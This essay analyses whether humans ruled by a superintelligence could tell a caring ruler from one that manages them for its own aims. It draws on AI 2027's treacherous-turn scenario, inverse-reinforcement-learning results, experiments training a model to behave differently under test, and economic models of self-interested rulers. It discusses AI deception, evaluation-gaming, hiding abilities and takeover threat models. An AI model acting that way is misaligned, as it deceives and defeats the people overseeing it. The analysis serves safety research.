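# Whether humans ruled by a superintelligence could tell a benevolent steward from a manipulative keeper

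## Two rulers that look alike, and what would count as evidence

If an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person governed the world, people would have to judge its aims from what they could see. A ruler that cares about people treats them well, but so may a ruler that wants them healthy, quiet and trusting for its own purposes. Good treatment alone would therefore not show which kind of ruler they had. Telling the two apart is a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. Similar, older problems appear in the philosophy of religion and the history of authoritarian states.

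AI 2027, a forecast written as a month-by-month story, describes such a world. In late 2029, an AI called Consensus-1 has no rival left. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, the world is more stable than it has ever been, and the Dow Jones index has just passed one million. Most people live on a luxurious basic income, and leaders and managers keep their roles only for show. Most of those who are still scared or unhappy turn to astonishing new entertainments rather than post angry complaints that have no effect. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but trust grows with each week that they don't.

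In the story, Consensus-1 has no concern for these people. Two earlier AIs, one American and one Chinese, presented it as a machine that wants both nations to flourish, but built it to serve themselves. It waits because more power makes success more certain, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone. This is a late example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own aims once resistance is useless. But nothing an ordinary citizen could see in December 2029 reveals its aims, because an AI that really did want everyone to flourish could have cured the same diseases and paid the same income.

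### Steward, keeper and handover

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion and planning. This is close to Bostrom's definition, which Sparrow (2023) adopts in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. A *steward* is a superintelligent ruler that aims for the good of the people it governs, by standards they would endorse if well informed. A *keeper* is a superintelligent ruler that maintains and manages people for some other aim and shapes what they believe about it. Consensus-1 was a keeper until mid-2030, but another keeper might never have a reason to stop being one.

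*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve possible futures with AI, and some of the rulers on it resemble the steward or the keeper. His "benevolent dictator" enforces strict rules openly, and most people approve. His "protector god" maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. His "zookeeper" is easy to recognise as a keeper because its humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. A zookeeper whose humans were happy would be hard to recognise. Catching a ruler hiding would not be enough to show that it is a keeper, because the protector god also hides and is kind.

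Whether a ruler means well is also a different question from whether anyone should live under it. Sparrow, a philosopher, argues that a superintelligence would make people unfree however kind it was. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. If Sparrow is correct, people would be right to feel dominated under either a steward or a keeper, so the feeling would not help them tell which one ruled them.

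The *handover* is the point after which humans can no longer remove or correct the ruler, and it can be reached suddenly or gradually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects it to be sudden. On this view, whoever switches on a superintelligence before solving the problem of its aims can never regain control because, as Bostrom argued, an unfriendly one would prevent its own replacement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a slower route, in which people make many small decisions that each save time or money, until they have lost the skills they would need to regain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes delegations that are often rational individually but may, in extreme cases, become irreversible together.

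People could not tell from their prosperity that this had happened. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it, and they note that people could still survive and have material plenty. On their account, people can delegate without being disempowered so long as they keep real decision rights and the option of replacing the system. In AI 2027, nobody notices that December 2027, a holiday season of booming growth and unusually friendly politics, is the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future.

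### Three keepers

"Some other aim" covers a lot of ground, and different aims would leave different traces.

A *dependent keeper* needs people for something. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models one version, a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims are not those its makers intended) that is too strong for humans to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. It starts from the idea that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people in this position to bees, whose keepers have an incentive to improve their welfare. An AI might nurture humans for similar reasons, or merely because they could be useful later.

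A keeper that cares for people because it needs them will stop when the need ends. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically once there were cars, and that the cow population may also fall when laboratories can grow meat. So we would expect such a keeper to treat people according to their usefulness, and to treat the old and the unproductive worse unless their comfort helps keep the others at work.

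A *distorting keeper* pursues something that resembles human welfare but isn't. Bostrom wrote in 2003 of a "false utopia" that people might judge desirable even though it had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes him and gives a cruder example, an AI that puts everyone on hallucinogenic drugs for their own good. The final page of AI 2027 has a stranger example, set after human extinction. Engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves sit in something like offices, read reports on what the AI is doing and excitedly approve of all of it, because their approval satisfies one of the AI's drives.

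The clause about standards that well-informed people would endorse separates this ruler from a steward. Without it, a ruler could change people until they liked whatever it gave them and then claim to have served them well. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) calls this "domesticating", a term it uses for manipulating people's preferences or restricting their autonomy. People under a distorting keeper might report being happier than people under a steward, since happy reports may be part of what the keeper wants. Evidence of such a keeper would lie in whatever its idea of welfare leaves out, and in changes to the people themselves.

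Some people hope for an *indifferent keeper*, which has no use for humans but leaves them alone because sparing them takes almost no resources, though a literally indifferent ruler could hardly do this. Soares argues that an AI with no concern at all for people would kill them, because the biosphere holds usable energy, the Earth freezes if the AI encloses or dismantles the sun, and humans left alone might build a competing superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agrees about an AI with zero motivation to spare people, and gives industrial expansion as the likely cause of death. But a tiny motive could be enough, since the same notes estimate that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control.

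People disagree about how likely a tiny motive is. Redwood Research puts the chance that it exists at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough to protect people from the expansion at about 70%. A reader who replied to the notes could not go above 10 to 15%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Soares, observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would readily spend far more than that on aims they barely hold, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might well build an improved copy instead of keeping the originals, which would make it a distorting ruler rather than an indifferent one.

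None of these estimates rests on data, so the exact numbers should carry little weight. More usefully, both sides agree that an "indifferent" keeper must have some faint reason to keep people. Such a keeper would be recognizable by how few resources it used on them. Keeping humans in a shelter on a ruined planet might satisfy a faint reason, though Redwood Research thinks that preserving the Earth as well would still probably take less than a billionth of the total resources.

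People's survival is evidence that their ruler has some motive to spare them, but it doesn't help them tell a steward from a keeper, because both keep people alive by definition.

### How far an observation should move belief

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, makes "decides nothing" exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

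The odds are the probability that the ruler is a steward divided by the probability that it is a keeper. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the ruler is a steward divided by its probability if the ruler is a keeper. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however pleasant it is.

Suppose someone thinks a steward and a keeper are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and then hears a neighbour say that she is content. In this invented example, the probability of such a report is 0.95 under a steward and 0.90 under a keeper. Hearing it multiplies the odds of a steward by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so they become about 1.06 to 1. The probability of a steward is then 1.06 / 2.06, which is about 51%, up from 50%.

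An observation with a probability of 0.6 under a steward and 0.1 under a keeper has a likelihood ratio of 6, so the odds of a steward become 6 to 1 and belief in a steward rises to 6/7, about 86%. This observation is much stronger evidence than a contented neighbour, even though a steward is much less likely to produce it, because a keeper would seldom produce it. *Separating evidence* is an observation whose likelihood ratio is far from 1 because one kind of ruler could not or would not produce it. A ratio far below 1 points to a keeper.

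The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, which the rule does not supply, so two people can agree completely on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the ruler. Someone who thinks keepers are nine times as likely as stewards starts with a 10% chance that the ruler is a steward. The strong observation raises that to 40%, and the contented neighbour raises it to about 10.5%.

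The rule also limits suspicion. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher asks how much the bare possibility of deception should count against inferring that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. He writes that if any conceivable trick is enough to block that inference, the result may be a paralysing distrust of every machine. He does not decide whether that makes the suspicion absurd or the danger greater. In the terms used here, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 only if faking is highly probable, not merely possible, and somebody has to argue for that probability case by case.

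One contented neighbour's report is weak evidence, and multiplying the effects of many such reports is correct only if they are independent, meaning that under a given kind of ruler one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's. If the reports were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.06 (more exactly 1.0556), a hundred of them would bring the odds to about 220 to 1, and a thousand to about 3 × 10²³ to 1, which is practically certain. A single agent that can influence all the reports breaks the independence condition.

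In the extreme case, a single policy determines everyone's mood. A steward's policy leaves all thousand people content with probability 0.95, and a keeper's does so with probability 0.90. A thousand reports of contentment then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, the same as one report, so belief that the ruler is a steward stays at 51%. Actual populations would fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent reports, since some of people's griefs and joys don't depend on policy. More reports add evidence only to the extent that they reflect things the ruler doesn't influence.

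Counting discontented people instead does not solve the problem. If their reports were independent, about 50 people in a thousand would complain under a steward and about 100 under a keeper, a difference that a careful pollster could easily detect. But a keeper that knows what a steward's figure would be can aim for 50. Different kinds of evidence can also depend on each other in this way. If one agent influences the newspapers, the hospitals and the census, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

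### Three questions for any kind of evidence

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios for a superintelligent ruler. To help estimate them, we can ask whether a keeper could fake the evidence, whether it would bother to, and who controls the instrument used to collect the evidence.

Some signs of benevolence are easier for a manipulative keeper to fake than others. Saying kind words takes no special ability. Other signs might require the keeper to give up what it wants, which would defeat the purpose of faking them. Even a superintelligence's cleverness does not remove every such trade-off.

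A keeper that can fake benevolence may still have no reason to. Before the handover, it may lose everything if people find it out. Afterwards nobody can remove it, so any reason to pretend has to come from somewhere else. That reason may differ between a dependent keeper, which wants people to go on working, and an indifferent one, which would hardly notice their opinion. If a keeper could fake a piece of evidence but has no reason to, that evidence can still distinguish it from a steward.

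The question about the instrument concerns what people have observed. Citizens know that life expectancy has risen only because they have seen a figure. In AI 2027, the AI that precedes Consensus-1 has largely designed the system that monitors it. It knows which findings would make the human oversight committee halt its work, and it keeps them from the committee. An *independent measure* is one whose instrument, record and interpretation the ruler does not control. All three conditions are necessary. A figure for life expectancy depends on a register of deaths, a statistical office and the software they use, and a ruler that controls any one of these can choose the figure.

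## Formal results on inferring aims from conduct

Even if people could independently measure everything their ruler did and had a complete, honest record of its decisions, they would still have to infer its aims. Several mathematical results concern how much can be inferred about an agent's aims from its conduct.

### Any conduct fits any aim

Computer scientists call the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does *inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe the agent's wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and its conduct as a *policy*, the action it takes in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a *planner*, which turns the reward function into the policy and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. With p for the planner,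 R for the reward function and π for the policy:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to name one of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. So if we allow every possible planner, no conduct rules out any aim.

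Take a ruler that can either treat sick people or neglect them, and that always treats them. At least three explanations fit.

| Reward for treating | Reward for neglecting | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | picks the action with the highest reward | treats |
| 0 | 1 | picks the action with the lowest reward | treats |
| 0 | 0 | treats, whatever the rewards are | treats |

A ruler that treats every sick person might want people to be well and choose actions that achieve this. It might want them to be ill and always choose actions that defeat its own aim. Or it might want nothing and treat people out of something like habit. Observing a million more patients wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the ruler would treat every patient under all three.

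Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out a ruler that is malicious but fails at malice every time, absurd as that sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any program for a planner and a reward function also gives you the policy, since you can run the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation that the ruler wants nothing and just follows its policy is barely longer than that minimum, so it is among the simplest available. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost no length, so you can't use simplicity to distinguish an aim from its reverse.

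This depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to record exactly how people err.

In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" to infer an agent's aims from its behavior. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't be derived from observation alone. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives, and their judgments often agree, so they must share many of them.

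It seems safe to assume that a superintelligence plans well. This rules out a ruler that intends harm but fails to cause it, but another ambiguity remains, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice, who can call or fold, has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense under either.

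A ruler that treats the sick could be like Alice. A steward treats them because they are better off healthy, and a dependent keeper treats them because it believes healthy people produce more. Just as we could watch Alice play another hand in which she knew Bob's cards, we could watch whether the ruler also treats sick people who will never work again.

### Conduct under test

Watching an agent in other circumstances is less useful if the agent behaves differently when watched. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this case. In the paper, a hypothesis about an agent's aims is a full account of how it would act in every possible interaction. Testers see a finite set of interactions, which Santos-Grueiro calls an evaluation regime. The agent may detect a signal correlated with being tested, such as the format of a question. All hypotheses that predict exactly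 the same observations in the tests form an *indistinguishability set*.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The testers observe the agent's conduct only in a finite part of the possible interactions.
- The agent's conduct can depend on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses agree about everything in the tested part and disagree outside it.

If all three hold, no test in that regime can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of any recorded interaction depends on what the testers do and how the agent replies, and both are the same under either hypothesis. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however many tests of the same kind the testers run.

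The result depends mostly on the last condition. If two hypotheses predict the same test results, it follows almost immediately that the tests can't separate them. The more interesting question is whether real agents can meet the conditions, and Santos-Grueiro gives two examples.

One example is a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but appear only half the time in deployment (ordinary use). A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees few of them. Over 100,000 test runs, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

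The other example is a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is small enough to train on a single graphics processor. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output the label REFUSE when told in its opening instruction that it was being evaluated, and COMPLY when told that it was deployed. The model chose the trained label every time on requests that were not in the training data. A tester who used only the evaluation instruction would have seen the model refuse every time.

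Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. Over 2,880 cases, the share of correct labels fell to 15.9%. Two thirds of the outputs had no valid label, and 959 of the remaining 960 were labelled REFUSE, including those where the instruction announced deployment. So the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognize tests in general. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as further evidence that conduct in one test is a poor guide to conduct in slightly different circumstances. But a tester could also have broken this switch by rewording a sentence, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to confuse.

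Santos-Grueiro built the switch on purpose and used harmless labels, so the experiment shows that such a model can exist but not that ordinary training produces one. A critic might object that training favours simple policies and would not add a switch nobody asked for. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and standard methods were enough to create one, but those examples explicitly rewarded the switch, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

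The theorem is conditional, and Santos-Grueiro says it does not make behavioural tests useless or imply that a well-behaved agent is deceptive. Tests still catch agents that fail them. Suppose every steward would pass a certain kind of test, and 30% of keepers would pass by adjusting their behaviour to it. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which should raise an observer's confidence in a steward from 50% to 77%. But if the same 30% of keepers would pass every test of that kind, further passes would leave the figure at 77%.

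### The treacherous turn

An agent's conduct can depend on a signal by accident, as it would in a badly trained model that had never seen a bridge without guardrails. In the best-known form of the treacherous turn, the dependence is deliberate. Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, until better software makes such accidents rarer. People conclude from good data that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, and its behaviour inspires more confidence as it gets smarter. They let it out, with disastrous results.

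Before the turn, the AI cooperates more as it gets smarter, and once it is strong enough it strikes without warning or provocation. In Santos-Grueiro's terms, the signal is the AI's estimate of its own strength. While the AI is weak, that estimate is too low to trigger a strike in any test, so repeating the tests doesn't show what the AI will do once it is strong. To find out, testers would have to make a weak AI believe that it is strong, which is harder than rewording a question.

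A treacherous turn doesn't always require pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it is helpful, charming and profitable because it has no other way to do this. Later it works out how to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, and its early helpfulness was not an act. An AI like this would become a distorting keeper even though its early record contained no lies to detect.

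In another of his variants, the AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its makers to give the next system a similar goal. It malfunctions in some reassuring way, so the engineers believe they have learned something and trust its successor more. Even a fault that people find and fix could therefore serve the AI's plan.

Bostrom describes what could happen but does not say how often it would, so good conduct by a weak AI can still be some evidence of good aims. Danaher's worry about paralysing distrust applies to anyone who treats that conduct as no evidence at all.

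### Decades of good rule

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who knows an agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, still can't deduce its aim without further assumptions. A ruler's fifty-year record of governing well, though far longer than any laboratory test, is therefore not enough to deduce its aim without such assumptions, and a longer record wouldn't change this.

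Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to a fifty-year record because the record is finite. It matters which situations the record leaves out. In the lava simulation, the tests never included a bridge without guardrails. Under a ruler, the missing situation is a real conflict between what people need and what the ruler wants. If the ruler's factories need healthy workers, it has run excellent hospitals for fifty years while its interests matched theirs. Its aims would be tested when the factories no longer needed workers, or when people wanted land or energy that the ruler wanted for something else.

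After the handover, a keeper that intended to make a treacherous turn as soon as resistance became useless would already have made it, so each quiet year is evidence against such a keeper. Quiet years are not evidence against a keeper that still has some use for people, or one that is waiting to be more certain of success, as Consensus-1 was in AI 2027.

A long record of good conduct is evidence of a steward only to the extent that it contains conflicts whose outcome people could see. Suppose, for illustration, that a keeper behaves exactly like a steward until a conflict arises and then visibly puts itself first. If each year brings an independent 5% chance of such a conflict, the probability of fifty clean years under this keeper is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. If a steward's record would certainly be clean, the likelihood ratio is about 13, which is strong evidence for a steward. But if the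 yearly chance is 0.1%, fifty clean years have a probability of about 95% under the keeper, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.05. A ruler that plans the economy and shapes what people ask for can keep such conflicts rare.

A keeper could also give way in a conflict if imitating a steward mattered more to it than winning. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an agent that can draw every distinction a second agent draws can copy the second agent's behaviour exactly. No evaluator, however perceptive, can then tell them apart from behaviour alone. Mahran studies AIs that hide their abilities, and his model leaves out agents that remember earlier exchanges, as a ruler would. But the copying argument doesn't depend on what the agent is hiding, so it seems reasonable to extend it to aims.

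The proof shows that a perfect copy exists, but not that the keeper could work out what a steward would do in every case or would find the imitation worthwhile. Still, a mistake would not automatically expose the keeper. Mahran points out that a flawed imitation looks like some other honest agent unless the observer already knows how honest agents behave. People would have no confirmed steward to compare their ruler with.

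### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

One reply to all these results is that observers regularly infer the aims of humans and machines correctly because they know something about the agent besides its conduct. People might have such knowledge of their ruler too.

#### Known limits on the agent

The results are much more hopeful if people know how the ruler plans. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose the agent's environments can recover its reward function as fully as theory allows, with few experiments, while a single fixed environment is never enough. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), if agents usually choose better actions but keep a known kind of randomness, two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine their reward function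 up to an added constant, which doesn't affect conduct. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an easily checked condition for whether the observed agents are varied enough.

These methods require the observer to know how the agent turns its aims into actions, and people who can't follow their ruler's reasoning don't know that. They can fairly assume that a superintelligence plans well, but the methods require much more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exactly how far an agent may depart from the observer's model before the observer starts to draw faulty conclusions about its rewards. Nobody could check whether a superintelligence stayed within that margin. After the handover, people also couldn't choose the environments in which it acted,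 and they would most need to see it act where its interests conflicted with theirs.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores a different approach, in which the observer learns how an agent plans from tasks where its goal is already known, then uses that knowledge to infer its goals in other tasks. To use this method on a superintelligent ruler, people would need at least some acts whose purpose was beyond dispute, and such acts are hard to name if the ruler might be managing people's beliefs.

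Limiting the ruler's abilities helps only if the limits are severe. Santos-Grueiro notes that observers might identify an agent's aims if it were too simple to react to context at all, but no superintelligence is that simple. Limiting which sources of information the ruler controls is more promising. Mahran considers an agent that controls one source while the evaluator checks that source against others. The agent can then hide only the differences that all the other sources miss. For example, if the ruler writes the hospital reports but people dig the graves, it can lie about what someone died of, but if it lied about how many died, its figures would not match the number of graves. This protection does not depend on the ruler being less intelligent than people, so it survives under a superintelligence as long as some source stays out of its control. People would have reliable facts but would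 still have to infer the ruler's aims from them.

#### Unobserved trials

If the ruler can't tell when it is being tested, it can't save its good behaviour for tests. Santos-Grueiro puts a number on this. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any action under test and its probability in ordinary use, and let I be the information that the signal carries about which of the two the agent is in, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If both are equally likely beforehand, then:

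V ≤ √(2I)

With no information, the agent must behave identically in both cases. With 0.02 nats, the probability of any behavior can differ by at most 0.2 between them. An agent that knows for certain which case it is in has about 0.69 nats, which gives a bound of 1.18. This bound doesn't restrict the agent, because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

In a companion paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tries to remove the signal by training models so that simple probes can't detect from the models' internal states whether the models are being tested. The models had faults that appeared only on cue, such as agreeing with a particular kind of user about science or writing insecure code at certain times. The training reduced these faults without measurable harm to the models' other work. But in some cases the fault disappeared while the probes could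 still detect the cue, and in others it disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes conditional behaviour harder but can't guarantee its removal.

This assumption is unlikely to hold after the handover. People can't retrain a ruler they can't correct, and a ruler that runs the cameras and networks knows better than they do who is watching. Current models already distinguish tests from ordinary use at rates well above chance. The ruler also doesn't need a signal to know that it is in power.

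#### Knowledge of how it was built

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that reading Alice's thought process as a program could show what she wants when she plays poker. If the program computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she wants money. This inference works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, which is hard to establish when inspecting a real AI.

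Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Under that 1953 theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita argues that even if someone has certified a system as safe today, no general algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because an AI capable of checking it would itself need checking.

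These theorems concern a single method that must work for every program, so they don't rule out a proof about one particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle verify a fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation might be impractically long. People ruled by a superintelligence could therefore still know how it was built, but they would have to learn this before the handover. They would also need to know, without relying on the ruler's word, that it had not since rewritten the part they checked.

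## Whether a ruler that cannot be removed would still pretend

People who know nothing about how their ruler was built could still reason about its incentives. A keeper's most obvious reason to seem kind is that people might otherwise remove it, and it loses that reason after the handover, when they no longer can. If the ruler still treats people well decades later, the most likely explanation would seem to be that it cares about them. This argument from absent motive is the best case for treating a superintelligence's good conduct as evidence of its aims.

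Research on how states judge each other's intentions supports the argument. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that a state tries to reassure another only if the other would otherwise harm its interests. While a rising state is weak, it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. In the early 2000s, American observers could learn little about China's intentions from its cooperation with US-led institutions, because a hostile China would also have cooperated to avoid containment while its economy grew.

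A state's cooperation is better evidence of its goals when it is free to stop cooperating. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that withdraws from a region and leaves a rising state free to act there. A hostile rising state is then more likely to try to change the regional order, so continued cooperation suggests friendly goals. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a dissertation on the same idea, links the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe to the origins of the Cold War, and the British withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere to friendlier relations with the United States. But a declining state that discovers hostility this way can still contain its rival, whereas people who discovered it after handing power to a superintelligence could do nothing about it.

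### A game with two types of ruler

A *signalling game* is a model in which one player has a hidden type and another player has to infer the type from what it does. Here the ruler is either a steward or a keeper. It treats people well or badly, and they decide whether to resist. A steward treats them well because that is its aim. A keeper compares three quantities:

- g is what it would gain by treating people badly, such as land it wants or labour it needn't reward.
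- r is what it would expect to lose through their resistance if it did so.
- m is what good treatment is worth to it for any other reason.

A keeper treats people well when:

r + m > g

Some invented numbers show how its conduct can change.

| Situation | g | r | m | Keeper's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 10 | 100 | 2 | treats people well |
| After it, with a weak other motive | 10 | 0 | 2 | treats people badly |
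| After it, with a strong other motive | 10 | 0 | 15 | treats people well |

Before the handover, a benevolent steward and a manipulative keeper behave alike, which economists call pooling. Good treatment is equally likely from either (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help people tell which one they have. If resistance then stops mattering and the keeper has only a weak other motive to pretend, the two behave differently and people can tell them apart. If that other motive is strong, the two still behave alike, however secure the keeper is.

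So the argument from absent motive requires both that the ruler has nothing to fear and that m is smaller than g for most keepers. But g may be tiny if keeping people alive takes as few resources as Redwood Research estimates, and m is unlikely to be zero, since a keeper by definition maintains people for some aim. The main question is whether that aim also gives the keeper a reason to keep them well.

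### A ruler that lives off its subjects

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives a well-known explanation of how a selfish ruler can be mild, starting with the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. Warlords in the 1920s taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits his army suppressed.

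Olson explains that a *roving bandit* takes what he can and leaves, so people stop producing things worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* monopolises theft in one territory and collects it as a regular tax. He gets more in the long run if he takes only part of what people produce, prevents others from robbing or killing them, and pays for public goods that raise their income. Olson calls this stake in the subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

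*Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, applies this reasoning to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It would rather steal the zinc than pay for it. Thompson considers four situations, each with less protection for humans than the one before.

A human government can still punish the AI. The AI trades instead of stealing if it expects to be punished for theft, and it expects that only if humans would be better off punishing theft than tolerating it.

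Even if no government can punish an AI ruler, equally strong AIs may rule nearby. If the ruler takes all the zinc people produce, they move part of their production to a rival. A patient ruler therefore takes only some of the zinc and leaves enough to make people stay.

**A monopolist.** People have nowhere to go. The AI can take everything now, after which they have little reason to produce much, or it can tax them indefinitely. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first period, s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, and T the tax it could collect in every period. Its *discount factor*, δ, is the value it places now on one unit of zinc in the next period. It prefers to tax when:

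T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that stealing gives the AI 10 at once (S) and 2 in each later period (s), while taxing people gives it 6 in every period (T). The AI then taxes people if its discount factor δ, which measures its patience, is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, taxing them forever is worth 60 to the AI and stealing is worth 28. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan.

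In the trade-on-credit scenario, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no interest in people's future output. People respond by producing just enough to live on, since the AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Otherwise it ignores them.

Sanctions and competition protect people who can still punish or leave their ruler, so these mechanisms explain little about how it would behave after a full handover. Trade on credit depends on people being able to refuse work together, which a ruler that shapes their beliefs could probably prevent. The monopolist is the most relevant case here because it rules people tolerably even though it doesn't care about them and faces no resistance it needs to fear. Thompson extends the result to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, health care and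 education if they increased what it could extract over time.

A keeper that cannot be removed would also have a reason to pretend. Olson points out that a ruler collects the most tax only if his subjects are confident that he will always respect their property, because people who fear confiscation invest less. If trust makes people more productive, such a keeper gains by seeming to care, even though their distrust is no threat to it.

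Even so, such a ruler's spending might reveal its motives. In one of Olson's examples, an autocrat receives a third of any increase in national income. He spends on public goods only until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars, because his share of that is one dollar. A steward concerned only with national income would continue until the last dollar raised it by one dollar. If a ruler kept neglecting projects that would return two dollars for each dollar spent, people could suspect that it was living off them. But they would need to identify those projects, and they might depend on the ruler to calculate the returns.

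The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument largely assumes a ruler who behaves like a profit-maximising firm, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. If rulers with a large stake in their subjects' output can still be brutal, Thompson's monopolist may be less typical of keepers than his model suggests. Mild rule would then be somewhat better evidence of a steward.

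### Whether human work would stay worth taxing

Thompson's monopolist is mild only while human output is worth having. To defend the premise that it would be, Thompson appeals to *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if your own time is more valuable elsewhere. A superintelligence might be better than humans at making zinc, but it could gain more by leaving the zinc to them and using its computing power to design nanomachines.

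Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people produce as much as machines could with the resources people need to live. Suppose a person makes one kilogram of zinc a day but lives on land and energy that machines could use to make five. A ruler that wanted only zinc would do better without the person. Olson uses similar reasoning to explain why hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves, who would not have produced enough beyond their own subsistence to justify the effort of guarding them.

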